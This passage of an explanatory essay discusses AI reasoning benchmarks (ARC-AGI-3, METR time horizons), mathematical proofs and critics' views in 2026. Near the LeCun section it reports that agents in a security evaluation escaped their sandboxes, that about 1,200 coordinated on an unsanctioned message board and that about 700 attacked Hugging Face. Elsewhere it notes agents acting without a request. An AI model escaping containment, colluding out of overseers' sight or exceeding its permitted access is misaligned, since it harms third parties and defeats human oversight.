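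A correct grid can also come from the wrong rule. Suppose a puzzle is about finding the tallest object, but in every grid the tallest object also covers the most cells. A solver that only counts cells will get the right answer, then fail on a grid where a shorter object covers more cells. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, looked for such shortcuts using ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles, each built around a concept such as "inside" or "above". Models had to state the rule as well as produce the grid.

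Some models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text, but their rules relied on surface patterns more often than people's did. When the models received images, their accuracy fell sharply, though they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overestimated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and may have underestimated it with images. The study is limited because a model's stated rule may not be the one it used, and because the models date from 2025.

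### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, introduced in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), replaces the puzzles with games whose later levels build on earlier ones. A player who has misunderstood the rules is likely to get stuck, so it is harder to succeed with a rule that happens to fit a few examples.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn it can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. The 110 hidden games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately unlike them.

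The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level:

level score = (actions a typical successful person took / actions the model took)²

If a person took 10 actions on a level, a model that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 would get 1%, though the test stops a model after five times the human number. Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Beating the human number earns a small bonus, which can offset slower levels but not unfinished ones.

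A model that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and then got stuck would score about 6.7%. The best model at launch scored 0.50%, so it could hardly complete even the first levels efficiently.

ARC Prize's human score of 100% is a reference point, not an average. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game if at least two finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

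Scores on hidden games rose quickly. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, while the other keeps a model's reasoning between moves.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not reported |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
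| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 already solved 92.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles when it scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its skill at the puzzles had helped it little with the games, as Chollet's distinction between skill and general ability would suggest. But each version of the test has remained difficult for models for less time than the one before: about five years for the original puzzles, 16 months for ARC-AGI-2 and just over five months for ARC-AGI-3.

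### From wrong theories to working models

In May, ARC Prize examined 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 playing the public games. AI tools compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and people checked the findings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but could not work out how to use it. In one game, Opus had learned by its sixth move that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint. It never realised that it should copy a pattern on the screen by turning the container and then dipping it.

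Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and wasted moves by following the wrong rules. Chollet's account of stored programs predicts something close to this.

In the third type of failure, a model completed a level without identifying why its moves worked. Opus solved the first level of one game in 37 moves under the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

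GPT-6 Astra did much better at turning observations into rules it could use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a shorthand for each game. In a game with coloured parts that change length, one of its notes read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan of three changes in order. Other notes recorded the player's position and which point on the screen worked which control. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than humans on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

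In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. A language model had thus written a small version of the world model that LeCun thought was necessary for planning, although a game with fixed rules is far easier to model than the physical world.

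### How much the harness explains

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came from the same model on the same hidden games, but with different harnesses. The standard harness keeps the model's visible replies but discards its hidden reasoning after every move. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, keeps that reasoning and summarises the history when it grows too long.

The dispute began in July, when OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The model could see its moves and short notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record when it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The original settings may also have caused some of the failures seen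 in May, such as forgetting a correct idea, but are less likely to have caused others, such as mistaking a new game for Breakout.

Astra's results support OpenAI's explanation, because preserving the model's reasoning from earlier moves affected its score more than increasing its reasoning effort on each move. With that reasoning preserved, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort, including none. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

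The adapter mainly gives the model back its own earlier text, which an autoregressive model normally continues from, and adds no information about the games. The high score is therefore fair evidence of what such a model can do. However, TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it is a poor basis for comparison with models tested another way. Many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%.

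Other harnesses supply more of the method. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of play, and use it to plan. In July, models that did poorly in the standard harness scored about 99% on the public games this way. NVIDIA (2026) used its own harness to raise Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from 30% to 100%. These results show that the models could carry out a good strategy, but people had designed it.

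Public scores are also easy to inflate. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves. A more serious harness, built by researchers at Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet proposed that a harness may use general settings open to every customer, but nothing made for the test or based on knowledge of its format. The adapter meets this rule, and ARC Prize now publishes scores with and without it. Even without the adapter, the best result rose from 0.50% in March to 81.2% in November, so the harness cannot account for most of the progress.

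### Training for the format

ARC Prize's rules cannot stop developers from generating thousands of games in the same style for models to practise on, as they could with grids. Anthropic did not explain how Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, about four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* called targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible factors.

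The scores of cheaper models give some reason to suspect this. Several are good at both sets of grid puzzles but can barely play the games, as these figures from ARC Prize show:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
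| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small are almost level on the grids, yet Sonnet scores nearly 30 times as high on the games. If solving grids and learning games drew on one general ability, the gap should be much smaller. Perhaps Anthropic trained Sonnet on similar games and Thinking Machines did not train Inkling on them. Or Sonnet may have had more practice at other long tasks, such as operating software, which would have taught it a more general skill. The scores in the ARC-AGI-3 column also come from different harnesses, and the scoring squares efficiency, which makes a moderate difference in play look larger.

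Astra cannot have simply recalled solutions from practice, because the hidden games have their own rules and no developer has published solutions to them. It still had to discover how each game worked. It is unclear how much experience with similar games Astra needed to become good at this, which is the quantity that matters in Chollet's definition of intelligence. The number of moves it makes in a new game does not measure that experience, because it leaves out everything the model learned in training.

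The games are also simpler than most unfamiliar situations. The same action in the same state always has the same result, nothing changes while the player thinks, and some people found a way to win each game within about 20 minutes. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and says that Astra's result is not proof of general intelligence. Testing Astra with its reasoning preserved cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or around $340 a game, compared with about $13 for each game a person attempted.

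### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems are new to a model in a different way, because its training data may include everything written about them but cannot include the solution. Several such problems were solved in 2026. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture states that any network that stays connected when any single link is removed has a collection of closed loops that together pass along every link exactly twice.

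OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on October 18 and put it into the proof checker Lean the next day. People had posed the question and developed the theory around it. The new result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a related problem, in every dimension. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case in 2025.

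Humans played a more direct part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude and released the proof on November 20. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of code in the Lean language, whose community certified it as correct a day later.

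Kambhampati's worry about the Clever Hans effect applies only partly here. The horse's questioners knew the answers, but nobody knew a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge could not have given one away. Alpöge could still have supplied the decisive idea. The result therefore shows that an expert and a model can solve such a problem together, but not that the model could have done it alone.

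In every case, people had also stated the question precisely in advance. The unit distance problem, which AI also settled in 2026, dates from 1946, when Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Someone who wants to understand why a business is losing customers rarely starts with such a clear question.

These proofs are strong evidence against the view that language models only retrieve. A model could have learned each technique from the literature, but it had to combine them into an argument that nobody had written. In 2024, Chollet thought language models were very poor at combining techniques in this way.

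Results in mathematics are weaker evidence about unfamiliar fields. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and exact feedback on whether their answers are correct. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well, because it has centuries of published work and Lean can check each step of a proof. In the ARC games, by contrast, a model starts with little knowledge of the game, though the game is easy enough for ordinary people.

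None of the results here covers a hard problem in a field where models have little training data and no program can check the answer. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

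## Can they work for hours without a person?

An agent that can solve a hard problem may still be unfit to work alone, because a long job gives it many chances to go wrong. In 2023, programs that ran GPT-4 in a loop usually failed at tasks that take a person more than a few minutes. By late 2026, the best agents could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a week. But they are reliable only on much shorter tasks, and they succeed less often at the messy work people do in real jobs.

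### Agents that went in circles

The developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT in March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. The user typed in a goal, and GPT-4 broke it into steps and chose commands, such as web searches, for the program to carry out. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, worked through a list of tasks that the model kept adding to.

Both programs attracted great interest and mostly disappointed. Users found that the agents repeated searches they had already made, or kept adding subtasks until their work no longer served the original goal. The harness was partly responsible. The standard version of GPT-4 could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so earlier results soon no longer fit, and an agent might well repeat a search because the record of it was gone.

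More careful tests gave similar results. In 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, gave four simple agents 12 tasks, such as finding a password on a computer or setting up a language model on a server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. That December the team became a separate organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., METR, 2025) examines why agents failed in 31 runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by the reasoning model o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its failed runs, and o1 did so in two. The most common fault in o1's runs was giving up too early, which happened in 16. o1's failures came on harder tasks, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it fits the laboratory evidence that reasoning models recover from errors more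 often.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. **Time people on the tasks.** The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one that takes three seconds, the person picks out which of four files is a shell script. In one that takes eight hours, the person makes a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks it had only researchers' estimates.
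2. **Run the agent.** Each agent attempted every task about eight times, and software scored each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. **Fit a curve.** The curve gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task.
4. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has this form:

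P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, b is about 0.86, and the curve gives a 36% chance of success on a four-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour one.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long run may even be a sign of repeated failures, which can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

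A developer cannot get a long time horizon by adding up short tasks. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### From five minutes to a working week

METR's estimates have risen quickly:

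| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The pace then increased. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

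The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% range was about 1 to 4.5 hours for GPT-5 and about 2 to 20 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports that it was 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Her colleague David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

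The ranges widened because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find where the curve crosses 50%, it needs some tasks the agent usually completes and others it usually fails. But most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the data did little to rule out a much longer horizon. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

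That November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from press coverage of this update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for both that figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. "A working week" is only approximate, because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Hiring enough experts to spend a week or more on each task is expensive.

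Even measured human times can be inaccurate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's method also leaves out people who failed. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful experts' times suggest.

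A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth after GPT-4 less impressive, but not the growth since 2025, when the leading models were already past 30 minutes.

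### Failure as a half-life

METR's data offer a way to test LeCun's claim that small errors compound until long answers fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a person. Its 50% horizon, h, then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

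This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has a 25% chance of completing a task that needs both days. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to do it reliably. The third column applies this to a 12-hour horizon, like that of Claude Opus 4.6. The last column gives Ord's estimate of how long it would take to close the gap if horizons doubled every seven months.

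| Success required | Longest task, compared with the 50% horizon | With a 12-hour horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3.9 hours | about 1 year |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1.8 hours | about 2 years |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 10 minutes | about 4 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 1 minute | about 6 years |

An agent that could complete day-and-a-half tasks 50% of the time would thus be 99% reliable only on ten-minute tasks. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

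The half-life model also explains how horizons could grow so fast while errors still compounded. It translates GPT-4's five-minute horizon into about a 13% chance of failing each minute, and a 12-hour horizon into about 0.1%. So developers made hours of work possible on METR's tasks by making errors rarer without eliminating them, and LeCun had accepted that errors could be made rarer.

The same reasoning explains why the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at about the same rate. If the risk of failure per minute halves, the horizon doubles at every success rate.

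### How well the half-life fits

Ord found that his curve fitted the data in METR's first paper about as well as METR's own curve, although his has one adjustable number instead of two. He compared them by eye and called for a statistical test. His curve fits later language models less well. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from a post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and METR published those for Claude Opus 4.5.

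| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 290 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

Every measured 80% horizon is shorter than predicted, and the gap widens with each model in the table. Compared with GPT-5, Opus 4.5 could complete much longer tasks half the time, but only barely longer tasks 80% of the time.

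Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a curve that allows the risk to change during a task:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

This is Ord's model when κ (kappa) is 1, but when κ is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction in a follow-up, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Agents do better than Ord's original model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

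The second half of that correction matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent alone, because it shortens the tasks the agent is predicted to complete reliably. With a 12-hour horizon and κ between 0.6 and 0.9, the predicted 99% horizon falls from ten minutes to between 40 seconds and six and a half minutes. These numbers lie far outside the range METR has measured, so they show how sensitive the prediction is to κ rather than how reliable Opus 4.6 was.

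A falling risk might mean that agents settle into a task or catch early mistakes, but it can also result from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the rest, and the risk within each task stays constant. It would succeed about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A single half-life of that length would predict 2% success on eight-hour tasks, but the agent would succeed on 25% of them, because it would still complete half of the easier kind.

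METR's results suggest that such differences are large. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk of failure depended only on task length, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that plotting success rates against task length can never tell the two explanations apart, and that researchers need repeated runs of the same task.

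So GPT-5's failures on these tasks came largely from problems it could not solve at all, rather than from random slips that another attempt might avoid. This weakness differs from the one LeCun described, and retrying helps much less with it.

People's success also falls more slowly than a constant risk of failure would imply. Ord notes that METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. At a constant risk, the 12-hour figure would be only 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the figure for four half-lives, but 12 hours is eight.) People may be better at repairing their mistakes, but the testers also varied in skill, which would flatten the curve just as a mixture of easy and hard tasks would.

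### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each comes with complete instructions and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded, and none involves working with other people. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

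Work that passes its tests can also be unacceptable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. They objected to the quality of the code and to breaches of the project's conventions. If the same share held elsewhere, an agent whose work passed the tests on 80% of tasks would produce acceptable work on only 40%.

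Some of the best evidence on real work comes from inside OpenAI. In November 2026, the company published estimates of how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
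|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and on the longer ones it nearly tripled. The figures also provide a rough test of whether the half-life holds for real work. Tasks in the second row are about twice as long, so if it held, October's success rate would have fallen from 46% to about 21% (46% squared). It fell only to 35%. As on METR's tests, the kind of task seems to matter as well as its length. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

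These estimates do not come from a controlled test. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. A researcher may also step in to save time when the agent would eventually have succeeded alone.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks such figures show that extrapolations from METR's chart are badly misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons in internal data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons METR's trend would predict for the same models. The predictions were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. According to Faisal, the real horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

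The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from scores on other tests. METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to the project, and when it tested repairs to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced employee, a task it lists as one hour might count as five hours or more on METR's scale. That could explain much of the 33-fold gap. Using an 80% success rate as the cutoff also makes the gap look larger, because the agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Still, a manager cares how long an experienced employee would take, and on that scale the agents could reliably do only short tasks.

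The newest models also fell short in independent tests in November 2026. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. A model that falls short of that standard can still save people time, but someone has to check and finish its work.

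METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged whether they could use them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There were too few tasks of this kind to show much about the rate of progress, but Faisal notes that Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" on test design. A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar".

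Reinforcement learning plausibly explains the difference, because it depends on scoring many attempts quickly. A program can score code that way, but finding out whether a research direction was a good choice may take a year.

In real work, an agent can also make mistakes that it cannot undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the agent's workspace. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. The number of steps is a poor measure of risk in a case like this. Requiring a person's approval for those two actions would have prevented the damage and let the agent do the other 96 alone, although the run would no longer count as fully autonomous.

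### Carrying out a goal and choosing one

In all these tests, a person chose the task. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. The system is autonomous in that it works without help, but it doesn't set its own goals, which autonomy in Chollet's sense requires.

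The boundary between pursuing a given goal and choosing one is not perfectly sharp, because an agent with a broad goal has to choose many smaller ones. In 2026, some agents carried out long series of actions that nobody had requested. These cases show that agents can keep up a complicated effort without step-by-step instructions, but they don't show that agents can choose worthwhile goals.

Time horizons also don't measure learning over months. An agent starts each METR task with no memory of the previous one. A new employee gradually learns how the code works, whom to ask and which shortcuts cause trouble, and the difference between METR's contractors and its own staff suggests how much this knowledge can help. A harness can save notes for the next task, but the model's weights normally stay the same until its developer trains it again. So an agent could complete a week-long task on its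 first day and be no better at the job six months later.

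## What the critics say now, and whether reasoning models count against them

All three critics describe language models somewhat differently from how they did in 2023. LeCun now says they are good at programming and mathematics but will not learn how the physical world works. Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models solve problems their predecessors could not, but still thinks they mostly retrieve. Chollet has changed his mind the most, though he does not think the best models have general intelligence. All three could argue that reasoning models are not the systems they criticised. That is a good defence of the claim that scale alone is not enough, but not of the claim that a system writing one token at a time can never plan.

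### LeCun: language was the easy part

In November 2025, LeCun told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he was leaving after 12 years at the company. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), his new company, AMI Labs, is building world models instead of bigger chatbots and has raised a reported $1 billion. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun said language models were useful but would not lead to real intelligence.

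In Seoul that October, he said he thinks next-word prediction works very well for programming and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Korea Herald. He argued that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. As evidence, he said that nobody has built a robot that can do a job without training for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, while a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice.

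In October 2023 he had written that these models had "very limited reasoning and planning abilities", and he made no exception for mathematics. The new claim is narrower, and it fits badly with his formula for compounding errors. If the formula were right, models should do worst on long proofs, because a single wrong step can ruin a proof.

Predictability is also a doubtful explanation for the successes. Nobody could have predicted the text of a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. Another possible explanation is that a computer can check answers in programming and mathematics, which lets developers use reinforcement learning. If so, language models should also become good at physical tasks that a computer can simulate accurately and score, whereas they should keep struggling with those tasks if LeCun is right.

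LeCun's comparison with the teenager leaves out about 17 years of watching things move, which his argument about children treats as the main source of their knowledge. Developers have also built self-driving cars mostly with other kinds of AI. The lack of a car that can drive anywhere therefore shows that the physical world is hard for AI in general, not that language models are unusually bad at it. A more direct test would be to have a token-by-token model control a robot doing an unfamiliar household job. If it learned the job in a few hours, LeCun's present claim would be hard to defend. AMI's funding shows that investors believe in his alternative, but it does not yet show that the alternative works.

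In July 2026, OpenAI's agents unexpectedly broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. In an interview that Fortune published on October 1, LeCun blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

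Bad sandboxes can explain how the agents got out, but not how they carried out the attack. METR, which investigated the incident in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. People had set the original task, so the incident does not show that agents choose their own ultimate goals. But the agents could not have carried out the attack without planning, however weak the sandboxes were.

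### Kambhampati: better guesses from the same mechanism

Kambhampati's group called o1's results on PlanBench "a quantum improvement" in September 2024, but stressed that the model was expensive and unreliable. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, April 2025) added results for DeepSeek-R1, which solved 97% of the plain Blocksworld problems and 42.6% of those with misleading names, at about a twentieth of o1-preview's price. The paper described reasoning models as "better generators", which guess correctly more often than ordinary language models but still need an external verifier if the answer has to be right.

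In their view, the training works by "compiling reasoning into retrieval". Reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that a verifier marks as correct. This builds some of the verifier's work into the model's guesses, so the model afterwards solves more problems with no verifier present. A model trained to multiply numbers of a certain length soon gets worse as the numbers get longer, so developers have to repeat the training for larger problems.

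The method also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts during training, the verifier has about a 1.6% chance of finding even one correct answer, so there would usually be nothing to reinforce.

This account fits what is publicly known about how developers train reasoning models, but it changes the meaning of "retrieval". In 2023, critics used retrieval to explain why GPT-4's plans failed when the names were changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without tools, solved only 6% fewer problems when researchers scrambled the names. If training can compile a procedure that works with new names and new arrangements of blocks, "retrieval" describes where the procedure came from and no longer identifies anything the model cannot do. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence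 means shifting the testing part of generate-and-test into the generating part, and by that standard the training they describe produces intelligence.

Kambhampati's wording has also moved back and forth. His group called o1 an approximate reasoner in 2024. In 2025 they wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models had gone beyond approximate retrieval. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that by July 2026 he placed reasoning models between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. "There is no extra magic," he said of the difference between reasoning models and other language models. He replied "We are in wondrous times" when the magazine asked about OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem.

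So he has kept his explanation but no longer predicts that the models will fail at hard problems in general. He still expects them to fail at problems above a certain size, a limit he calls the inference horizon, because he thinks they have mostly learned a growing set of examples rather than the algorithm behind a type of problem. Researchers could test this by training a model on towers of up to ten blocks and then giving it 500 blocks. If it succeeded just by reasoning for longer, he would have little reason left to call this retrieval. Results from commercial models cannot settle the question, because outsiders do not know how large the problems in their training were.

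### Does it matter what a chain of thought says?

Kambhampati's most direct evidence concerns the text that reasoning models write before they answer, which looks like someone working out a problem. He calls it "mumblings" and compares it to muttering to jog one's memory. In his view, the words need not make sense as long as they make the right answer more likely to come next.

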